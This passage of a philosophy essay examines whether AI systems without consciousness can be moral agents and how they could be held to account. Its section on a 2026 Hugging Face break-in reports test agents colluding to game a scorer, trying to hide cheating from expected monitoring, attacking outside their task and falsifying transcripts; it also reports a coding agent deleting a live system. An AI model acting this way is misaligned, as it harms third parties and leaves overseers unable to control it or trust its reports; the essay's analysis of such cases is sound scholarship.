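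Suppose the dispatcher looks for ways to save patients that nobody asked it to find, gives up other goals when they conflict with a patient's survival, and does both when no one will check. In Semler's sense, it wants the patients to live. Semler suggests that a non-conscious agent might even have more desires about others than about itself, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its own desires. Véliz could still deny that the dispatcher *values* the patients' lives. But if no pattern of motivation could count as valuing, then "valuing" just means a kind of feeling, and we would still need an argument that accountability requires that feeling.

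### Feeling that a choice is one's own

Véliz also argues from autonomy. She considers eight meanings of the word that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished, and concludes that only two bear on moral agency: governing oneself and responding to reasons. She argues that a moral zombie can't govern itself because its goals aren't its own. To make a goal its own, it would have to endorse the goal, and it can't feel approval.

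On Frankfurt's account, endorsing a desire means wanting to act on it. If an ordinary desire needn't involve feeling, it is unclear why a desire about a desire should. Véliz also rejects the idea that moral agents must identify with what they do. Her example is a calm person who one day screams at a partner and doesn't identify with the outburst, but is still a moral agent. Véliz can say that this person has the capacity for felt approval and the zombie lacks it. But if the person is still responsible for actions without felt approval, Véliz needs to explain why the capacity for it matters so much.

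Other accounts of autonomy might do better. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen points to plausible views on which autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness, though his subject is which beings we owe moral concern. *When Doctors and AI Interact* sides with Véliz and adds that a responsible agent must be aware of its capacity to decide, because otherwise it can't take an action as its own. The paper also calls this awareness a "feeling of freedom".

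Knowing that one can decide is different from feeling free. A clerk may feel trapped in his job, although he could leave whenever he liked. If his manager tells him to falsify a customer's records and he does, he is to blame, because he knew he could refuse. This knowledge was available to his reasoning, which is again access consciousness. A system would also have to represent the decision as its own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's question about whether such first-person representation requires experience is unresolved.

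### "Wrong" and "red"

In 2016 the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued that a robot without emotions could not have the concept of moral wrongness. Semler reports that he compares it to the concept of red. Imagine a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from everything she touches. She could sort tomatoes from cucumbers and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she couldn't really grasp how colours are connected to moods such as calm or happiness, because the connection depends on what colours look like. His argument about wrongness has a similar form:

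1. To have a concept is to be able to use it correctly.
2. Using "morally wrong" correctly requires mastering when certain emotions are appropriate.
3. Only a being that has such emotions can master this.
4. Therefore, a being without emotions does not have the concept.

Semler accepts that having a concept means being able to use it correctly, but thinks Rodogno's standard for correct use is too strict. The blind woman may miss a few inferences about red, but it would be odd to say that she has no concept of red. Semler also mentions Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns something when she first sees red, but Semler says they take for granted that she already had the concept. Some of them think she acquires a further concept, of what red looks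 like, so the story supports Semler's argument only if moral agency doesn't require a further concept of this kind.

The weakest premise is that only a being with emotions can become good at judging when emotions are appropriate. Semler suggests that the blind woman could learn that blue calms people, and could guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Similarly, a man who has never been jealous can often tell whether his friend has good reason to be by looking at what the friend's wife has been doing.

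Predicting an emotion is different from judging that it is appropriate. Suppose a crowd is furious with a man for a theft he didn't commit. A program that only predicted the crowd's anger would label him a thief too. Seeing that the anger is undeserved requires finding out what he did, and sharing the crowd's anger would make this harder. The example also casts doubt on the premise that we need emotions to recognise wrongness. If anger is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, we must be able to recognise the wrong before we can tell whether to be angry.

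Rodogno also argues that people need emotions while they are growing up in order to grasp wrongness. Semler answers that there may be other ways to learn the concept, such as from examples or explicit definitions. We would have to find out by trying whether anything could learn it completely in this way.

### Moral judgment without a rulebook

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots can't replicate moral judgment even in principle. According to Semler, they hold that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, and that nobody can therefore program moral deliberation.

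Véliz gives the example of a programmer who might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. But children cry when a nurse vaccinates them. The programmer could add exceptions for vaccines and for breaking bad news, but the robot would still be following substitutes for morality and would go wrong in the next case nobody had thought of.

However, the argument uses "rule" in two senses. A moral rule is a general instruction such as "don't make people cry", and it may well be impossible to list enough of these. A computational rule determines how a program gets from one state to the next. A language model follows computational rules, but it learned to distinguish vaccination from cruelty by training on a huge amount of text, without an engineer listing the exceptions. One could call its billions of weights one enormous rule, because they fix the probability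 of everything it might write. But the laws of physics may govern a human brain just as completely, and this doesn't make moral judgment impossible for humans.

Semler's main objection is that this argument isn't about consciousness. If it worked, it would exclude a conscious robot that followed a rulebook and leave room for a non-conscious one that didn't. Purves and colleagues do suggest that moral judgment plausibly needs some "phenomenal quality". In 2017 Brian Talbot, with Jenkins and Purves, went further, claiming that robots can't make moral decisions or act for reasons because they aren't conscious. Semler objects that they don't explain why a lack of consciousness should have this effect.

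Véliz's version predicts that no system without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them, which we can partly check. For this reason, she claims that Moor's "explicit" and "full" ethical agents are the same kind. She wrote in 2021 that we can program an algorithm but never persuade it. Her example was the software that finds poor and vulnerable people and shows them advertisements for nearly worthless college courses. She argued that it can't wonder whether this is right, or give up the work for something more ethical.

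This was a fair description of advertising software, but it fits newer systems less well. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, avoided every harmful booking in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, although nobody had told it which ones were dangerous. Either Claude is sentient, in which case Véliz's argument doesn't exclude it, or a system without sentience can already do some of what she thought impossible. She could reply that its responses are still inadequate, and other models did much worse. She could also reply that it responds correctly without understanding why, but she would then be giving up the prediction and relying only on her claim about understanding.

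### Semler's argument and the capacities it leaves out

Semler argues that moral agency requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and that an agent can have each of these to the extent that moral agency requires without being conscious. The replies to Véliz and Rodogno cover much of this. On responsiveness to reasons, Semler adds that humans learn moral facts in several ways, such as hearing somebody scream, reading about an injustice or being told that a person is in pain. The agent needs the information, but it doesn't matter how the agent gets it.

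Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of a reason. Semler replies that people often do the right thing without feeling any pull, or while feeling pulled the other way. A tired father may feel only irritation as he gets up at night to comfort his daughter. Feelings can also make people behave worse. Semler cites Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they wouldn't be frightened or frustrated.

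The argument has two gaps. First, even if each of the four capacities can exist without consciousness, it doesn't follow that all four can exist together without it. Similarly, a hospital can give any one of its doctors Friday off, but not all of them at once.

The list of capacities may also leave something out. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* explains responsibility through attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, which people have towards each other as members of a community. Madva (2019) suggests that on such a view, a responsible agent must be able to have these attitudes itself, and that the attitudes essentially involve feeling. He is responding to Neil Levy, who argues that responsibility doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, and he thinks Levy begs the question against everyone who follows Strawson.

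The same objection applies to Semler's list, which contains no emotions. Semler admits that people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility won't be convinced, and may even take the argument as a reason to prefer their own view. They would still need to show that the feeling is the important part of attitudes such as resentment and guilt. Someone who resents a broken promise judges that another person has wronged her, demands an apology and trusts him less. If the dispatcher could do all this when an ambulance crew lied to it, and could recognise when others had the same complaint against it, it would have the social functions of resentment and guilt. A follower of Strawson could say that this is only a cold imitation, and might be right. But Strawson's essay is so persuasive partly because of how these attitudes work between people, and the dispatcher's attitudes would work in the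 same way.

### Whether the zombie case begs the question

A philosophical zombie has everything a human has except consciousness, so it would be an example of the capacities combined without consciousness. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed somebody. It knows that what it did was wrong, gives its reasons, explains why they were bad ones, and offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of what it feels like to be harmed or wronged. Semler doesn't see why this should stop us from holding the zombie responsible.

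Véliz would not accept this description. On her view, the zombie doesn't know that it did wrong, because it has never had the experience that would let it understand what it did. We could retell the story in words both sides accept: the zombie injures someone, later produces the sentences a remorseful human would produce, and hands over £500. It is much less obvious in this version that the zombie is responsible, largely because the word "knows" is gone.

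If Semler were using the zombie case to prove that moral understanding doesn't require consciousness, it would beg the question. But Véliz begs the same question when she calls moral zombies "incoherent" as moral agents, because that follows only if understanding pain requires having felt it.

The zombie case is more useful as a challenge to say what is missing. A zombie passes all of Hills's tests for moral understanding, changes its mind when it hears a good reason, and keeps promises that nobody else remembers. Whatever it lacks never affects its behavior, but may still matter. A perfect forgery of a Vermeer looks exactly like the original, and the difference matters because Vermeer painted only one of them. Véliz needs a similar explanation of why an undetectable difference in feeling should decide whom we may blame.

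Semler's thesis opens with a case that assumes less. An extraterrestrial called TJ arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets along with people, but scientists can't work out what goes on inside it. Semler asks whether our view of TJ would change if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. We can ask the same about consciousness. Suppose TJ takes a neighbour's car without asking, dents it, admits this and pays for the repair. Years later, a scientist proves that TJ has never felt anything. The neighbour may feel silly for having worried about hurting TJ's feelings, but it isn't obvious that she should stop thinking TJ was to blame for the dent.

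Some people will think that a moral agent must be conscious, and Semler agrees that this requirement has strong intuitive appeal. Part of the appeal may come from confusing moral agents with moral patients. If we learned that a system felt nothing, we would have good reason to worry less about what happens to it, and we could easily mistake this for a reason to expect less of it.

### Who has the burden of proof

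Semler doesn't claim to have settled whether a moral agent must be conscious. No existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. Semler offers two readings of the conclusion. On the bolder one, a robot with every relevant capacity except consciousness would be a moral agent. On the more cautious one, people who think consciousness is necessary now have to show either that a non-conscious system can't properly have the four capacities, or that moral agency also takes some further capacity that requires consciousness.

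The fact that every known moral agent is conscious doesn't by itself put the burden of proof on Semler, since every known moral agent also has a liver. When two things always occur together in humans, that is good evidence that one requires the other only if we can explain the connection. Véliz's explanation is a plausible account of how people usually come to care about each other, but it is less convincing as an account of why nothing else could produce that care.

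Véliz warns that if we wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame and so become more reckless. This danger is real but avoidable, since blaming the dispatcher would not excuse the city officials who put it in charge. The danger also doesn't bear on whether an algorithm could be a moral agent.

### What a possible zombie shows about systems we could build

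Consciousness could be necessary for moral agency in several senses:

- **By definition.** Nothing could count as a moral agent without being conscious, just as nobody could count as a widow without having been married.
- **By the laws of nature.** We can imagine a non-conscious moral agent without contradiction, but in our universe anything with the right capacities would be conscious.
- **In practice.** A non-conscious moral agent could exist, but engineers would never find a workable substitute for feeling.

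A coherent story about a responsible zombie would refute only the claim that moral agents must be conscious by definition. Chalmers, who made zombies famous, thinks that they are conceivable but that a physical copy of a human in our world would be conscious. The zombie is also a poor model for a program, because it behaves like us by having a brain exactly like ours, whereas engineers would have to produce the same abilities in some other way.

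If the laws of nature do guarantee that anything with the right capacities is conscious, the unconscious dispatcher described at the start of this section could not exist, because any program with all its capacities would be conscious. Many functionalists would expect this, because they think that consciousness consists in how a system's states interact. Véliz and Semler could then agree about every system that anyone will ever build, since none would have the capacities without consciousness. We could also tell whether a system was accountable by testing for the capacities, without a separate test for consciousness.

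Evidence can make the most difference to the practical claim. Semler concedes that feelings help humans notice moral problems quickly and act on them, and that it will be hard to give AI systems the relevant capacities without feelings. The results on harmful bookings suggest that some systems can notice ordinary dangers and act on them, and we have no good evidence that feelings make this possible. There is less evidence about motivation, because a model that stops a dangerous booking may be acting for the patient's sake or only doing what its training rewarded.

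Semler doesn't rely on companies as real examples of moral agents that aren't conscious, because companies consist of people who are. One could argue that a company can act morally only because its members feel things.

Semler also argues, in the January 2025 thesis, that no AI system is a moral agent yet, because existing systems lack beliefs, desires and intentions and have only a minimal degree of moral competence. If that is still true, current systems are not accountable, but for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

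## Holding a non-conscious agent to account

Suppose the inquiry decides that the artificial dispatcher had every capacity that accountability requires and is to blame for the cardiac patient's death, even though it feels nothing. The family will want to know what happens next. They would expect a human dispatcher to give her reasons, repair what she could, and accept a sanction.

The dispatcher can give reasons, and the inquiry can check them. Repair is harder because the dispatcher owns nothing, so any compensation will come out of the city's budget. A teenager who crashes the family car usually can't pay for the damage either. The city could set up an insurance fund for its program.

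Sanctions are the main difficulty. The city could take away half the dispatcher's ambulances, but that would mostly punish patients. It could switch the program off for a month, but a program that feels nothing has no obvious reason to mind.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict what the aircraft would do, or the commanding officer, who could not control it. He also rules out blaming the machine, with an argument that goes roughly like this:

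1. Something is morally responsible only if we can punish it.
2. To punish something, we must be able to make it suffer.
3. A machine cannot suffer.
4. Therefore, a machine is not morally responsible.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) quotes a similar requirement from Himma, who holds that punishment must be able "to produce an unpleasant mental state".

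The first premise is doubtful. If a man took a pill that permanently removed his ability to suffer, and then murdered his business partner, he would seem as responsible as any other murderer, even though no prison could make him suffer. Sparrow's defender could reply that the man learned what suffering was before he took the pill. But that is Véliz's argument about moral understanding, and it has nothing to do with whether we can punish him.

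The second premise is doubtful too. A rich woman who pays a parking fine without noticing has still paid a penalty. Perhaps a sanction only has to take away something the agent is trying to get or keep. If desires needn't involve feeling, as Semler argues, the city could sanction the dispatcher by giving another system the calls the dispatcher wants to handle. Someone who thinks punishment must harm its target will reply that losing these calls doesn't punish the dispatcher.

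Semler partly agrees with that reply. On the assumption that only conscious beings are moral patients, nothing we do to an artificial moral agent can wrong it, so we may treat it in whatever way gets the best results. We could destroy or repeatedly reprogram it. We could even punish it before it had done anything, or for something it never did.

If the assumption is right, all of this may be permissible, but the last two measures would not hold the agent to account. Suppose the city punished the northern district's dispatcher for the southern dispatcher's mistake. The northern dispatcher could correctly object that it had done nothing wrong. If the city ignored the objection, it would be treating the dispatcher as equipment.

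### Modifying an agent and resenting it

Floridi and Sanders avoid the problem by proposing that harmful programs be modified, disconnected or deleted instead of blamed. All three measures would work on the dispatcher, and none requires it to suffer.

Strawson's essay on resentment helps explain what these measures leave out. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Resentment is a response to the attitude somebody's conduct shows towards you. Strawson contrasts this kind of involvement with an "objective" attitude, in which we see a person as a problem to manage, treat or train. We take it mainly towards people who can't take part in ordinary relationships, such as someone with severe delusions, but we can take it towards anybody for a while, for instance when we are tired of arguing with them.

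Floridi and Sanders's measures belong to the objective attitude. If engineers retrain the dispatcher after the family complains, it may become safer, but the family hasn't held it to account. The family has held it to account if it corrects itself because it understands their complaint. Modifying a program that couldn't have understood the complaint makes good sense, but this is a substitute for accountability.

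The family might still feel that something was missing. Semler gives the example of a company whose organisation, rather than any one employee, is to blame for an oil spill. The company can pay compensation and review its safety procedures, but we also want someone to feel bad about what happened.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a functional version of guilt. The company can believe that it was at fault, direct anger at itself, submit to criticism, compensate the victims, and change whatever led to the harm. Semler accepts this and thinks it supports the view that such agents are responsible. But Semler also thinks people sometimes care whether anybody feels the guilt.

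Semler is probably right about what people want, although a remorseless murderer doesn't give it to them either. A follower of Strawson could answer that it at least makes sense to demand remorse from the murderer, but not from a program that can't feel guilt. So the family would have to give up that demand, but they could still demand that the dispatcher acknowledge what it did, help to put it right and act differently in future.

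### Companies and their conscious members

Companies are the best existing test of whether we can hold something accountable that has no feelings of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit propose three conditions for holding a group responsible:

- The group faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
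- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

None of the conditions mentions feeling. The city's ambulance service could meet them when deciding whether to let the dispatcher work unsupervised at night. The decision affects patients' safety, the service has test results and can interpret them, and it has a procedure for deciding.

One might think that the managers are the only ones to blame for what the service decides. List and Pettit's work on voting suggests otherwise. Suppose the service's policy is to run the program unsupervised if, and only if, doing so is both safe and cheaper, and three managers vote:

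| | Is it safe? | Is it cheaper? | Should it run unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the service votes on safety and cost and then applies its policy, it will run the program unsupervised, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. If a patient then dies, Tom and Ines can truthfully say they disagreed with the decision, but the service cannot, because the decision followed from its own policy and votes.

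The objection that companies consist of conscious people still applies, since everyone who voted could imagine a patient dying and dread it. Semler uses the same fact to explain why we trust juries, since every juror can feel something about convicting a person even though the jury as a group feels nothing. Companies are therefore good evidence that we can hold something accountable when it isn't itself conscious, but they don't show that we could do so if nothing within it were conscious either.

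The service could replace its staff with programs one at a time and, after the last person left, still answer letters, pay damages and revise its policy. If its accountability ended on that day, we would need to know what the last person had contributed. If she only counted the votes, her feelings can hardly have mattered. If she was the only one who understood why a patient's death was bad, losing her would matter a great deal. But we would then need to ask whether a program could have understood it too, so using companies as an example doesn't avoid the argument between Véliz and Semler.

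### Accountability as a standing in a practice

Another view is that accountability may be a status people confer on each other, rather than a capacity. Being a judge is a status of this kind. A woman is a judge only within a legal system that made her one, so nobody could discover that she is a judge by scanning her brain.

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose that we ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility, instead of asking whether machines meet the conditions for that agency. For the dispatcher, this would mean considering how valuable its work is, what harm it might do, and how including it would affect the way people treat each other.

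They admit that this raises a "demarcation problem", because any criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to be included. Requiring everyone to explain their reasons well, for example, would exclude some people with learning disabilities and still include a fluent chatbot. Deciding by social value alone causes a different problem. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should then hold infants responsible whenever it would be useful.

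Coeckelbergh proposes that we assign responsibility based on appearances. We don't examine other people's minds before we blame them, and a court can only reconstruct a crime from what people saw and said. He thinks we are justified in ascribing "virtual" responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears similar to us. This might lead to virtual, but not real, blame and punishment.

Behaviour is better evidence of feelings and understanding in humans than in machines. Semler argues that we can infer affection from a friend's behaviour partly because we already know that humans have feelings. Similarly, we can infer moral understanding from a person's behaviour partly because we already know that humans are capable of it. It is also unclear how virtual blame would help the family, who would still need someone to blame if it is only a way of talking.

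Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes a much stricter view, based on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language. For Brandom, to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Other people keep score of what the speaker is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. A doctor who says a drug is safe commits herself to the claim that it won't poison you, and you can demand her evidence.

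Fenoglio argues that when a human talks to a language model, only the human determines whether the output is correct and is accountable for what follows from it. The output has no standing until a human takes it up. On this view, neither a more capable model nor evidence that a model can report on its own internal states would change this, because the model lacks a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position.

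This describes fairly accurately how people treat language models now. But it cannot fully explain accountability, because then people could make anything accountable by agreeing to treat it that way. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, but giving the pigs the standing of defendants did not enable them to understand the charge or regret what they had done.

A practice can also wrongly withhold a standing. For centuries, English law generally prevented married women from making contracts in their own names, although they could make and keep promises. We can criticise the law for this only because the women in fact had that ability. So even if accountability is a standing, we need to know about an agent's capacities to decide whether it ought to have that standing.

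### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame can show how people already hold others to account. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions. "Experience" covered capacities such as hunger, pain and consciousness, and "agency" covered capacities such as self-control, planning and memory.

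When people judged which characters would most deserve punishment for causing a death, perceived agency mattered much more than perceived experience. When they judged which they would least like to harm, perceived experience mattered much more. They rated a robot as having some agency but almost no experience, and God as having a great deal of agency but little experience, so they didn't seem to think the two had to go together.

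Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested blame more directly in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). They told 513 people about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm, which either occurred or didn't. People blamed all three to a similar degree and considered them similarly reckless. They could say that the robot "knew" about the risk only metaphorically, but they generally didn't.

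People blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may realise that blaming a robot for real harm could let the responsible humans escape blame.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents but didn't expect this to deter the agents or achieve retribution. People were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which an agent would need to pay a fine. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. Joo warned that AI could become a scapegoat.

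These experiments are good evidence that people don't need to believe something has feelings before they blame it. They don't establish whether the blame is fitting, since people can blame a robot in a short story without consequence, and people also swear at printers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

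OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and meant to keep the agents apart. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents clearly decided, acted and planned. One of them assigned work to hundreds of others, and the group developed conventions for claiming or vetoing a task. They kept shared records, and the agent that started the main message board handed its research to a successor. Some deliberately risked failing their own exercise to discover something useful to the rest.

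Their foresight was good but not perfect. They predicted that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to hide the evidence, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Within hours, they had found a much simpler cheat that would probably have worked. They also attacked another company, partly because of a mistaken belief.

It is harder to tell whether the agents responded to moral reasons. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, but they could have recognised this without recognising that the attack wronged anybody, just as a plumber who rewires a customer's kitchen can know that he is going beyond the job without thinking that he is wronging the customer. At least one agent refused to take part after reasoning that the activity looked malicious. If it ran on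 the same model as those that joined, the others may also have been able to see a reason to stop, which would make them more like the careless nurse than the bear. However, one refusal is weak evidence about 700 agents.

Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They aimed much of their deception at the scorer. This makes them look less malicious, but it may mean that they gave little thought to the people affected.

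Even if the agents were blameworthy, holding them to account would be difficult. Many of their runs had ended by 12 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents ran on more than one model, so blaming "the model" would not identify a single culprit. Investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, but the agents had planted small falsifications in roughly 7% of those evaluated. Reading transcripts after the runs have ended can reveal the agents' reasons, but it does not make the agents answer for what they did.

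Nobody proposed to investigate the agents as possible defendants. OpenAI answered for the breach instead. It published its own report and gave METR's team access to its staff and data over six days. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating it.

OpenAI's answer was also limited. Its agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned remedies from the investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The Decoder describes METR's call for deeper independent investigations to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Investigators would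 need access that only OpenAI could give them.

### Blaming software and excusing its makers

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) share Véliz's worry that blaming software will protect the people behind it. They trace part of the problem to the word "autonomous", which can mean either working without step-by-step instructions or governing oneself. A company that blames an accident on its program's "autonomous behaviour" can draw attention away from the people who gave the program its permissions.

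Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.

A company can also escape blame by shifting it from the software to a person. Medsker and Virmani describe an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a defect but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for an automated system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. So even if we never blame software, we may still blame the wrong people.

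In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) responds to the recent break-ins with a rule for tracing responsibility along a chain. Nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, so whoever accepts something from further up the chain is responsible for accepting it. A language model might recommend an action, but the agent built around it chooses whether to carry it out, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Burgess imagines that society might treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

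This rule tends to put responsibility on the last party in the chain, who may know the least. If the dispatcher's seller hid bad test results, the city still chose to install the program, but the seller deserves more of the blame. Burgess allows negligence to change how blame is divided, so the rule is better for finding the people who made choices than for ranking their faults.

A more general reply to the worry about shielding is that humans and machines can share responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe cite Sven Nyholm's proposal to include machines in joint work on this basis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar idea from Sullins, who compares robots to guide dogs and spreads the credit for a good guide dog across the breeder, the trainer, the developer of the training programme, the user and the dog itself. The comparison is more natural for praise than for blame, since few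 people would hold a guide dog to account for leading its owner into traffic.

Sharing responsibility needn't reduce anyone's blame. If two men commit a burglary together, each is usually as guilty as if he had done it alone. Compensation works differently because there is a fixed amount to pay. Suppose a court awards the patient's family £500,000 and assigns 40% of it to the dispatcher, which has no money. The family will receive only £300,000 unless somebody else covers the other £200,000. Many legal systems deal with penniless wrongdoers by allowing the victim to recover the whole sum from any of the others. Under such a rule, the family could blame the dispatcher without losing any compensation.

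An official could also agree in advance to answer for the dispatcher. Behdadi and Munthe discuss a similar proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, and object that an agent that deserves blame still deserves it after someone else volunteers to take it. They are right about blame, but the official could still take on the duties to explain, apologise and arrange compensation. The family may care more about these than about who is ultimately at fault.

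### Which decisions to reserve for humans

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that even if artificial systems become genuine moral agents and we solve the problem of shielding, we should still prefer humans for some decisions, for reasons other than the quality of their decisions. Some roles call for more than moral agency, and on Semler's assumptions a non-conscious agent can't be wronged or feel emotions.

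Semler's thesis compares two cases. In the first, a mechanic must decide whether to let a customer jump the queue because her cat is ill. The customer needs somebody to consider her request fairly, and an artificial moral agent could do that. In the second, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks the soldier's relationship with her commander requires trust and a feeling of solidarity, and that the commander should feel the weight of the decision and have to live with it.

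Semler also argues that juries should consist of humans, because a defendant should face people who could one day be on trial themselves. An artificial doctor might be fine for a single screening, but a patient having years of treatment may reasonably want a doctor who can feel how serious her illness is.

The argument about feeling is weaker than it looks, since we don't check whether human commanders feel the weight of their decisions, and some surely don't. The argument about juries doesn't depend on what jurors feel. But it can't require that jurors could trade places exactly with the defendant, because then nobody over seventy could judge a young man accused of dodging the draft.

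The dispatcher falls between the mechanic and the commander. It has no relationship with the callers, and deciding who waits is like managing a queue, but its mistakes can kill people. Semler separately argues that we shouldn't leave difficult, high-stakes moral decisions to AI systems that aren't moral agents, partly because making them helps shape us as moral agents. On that view, the city could let today's programs handle routine calls and have a human decide whenever only one ambulance is left.

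Requiring human approval would help only if the human could really decide. Medsker and Virmani say that an overseer needs to know why the program recommends an action, what data it used and whether anyone can reverse the action. The overseer also needs time to think and the power to stop the program. If a city gives a night clerk four seconds to press "approve", the program is still making the decision, but the clerk takes the blame.
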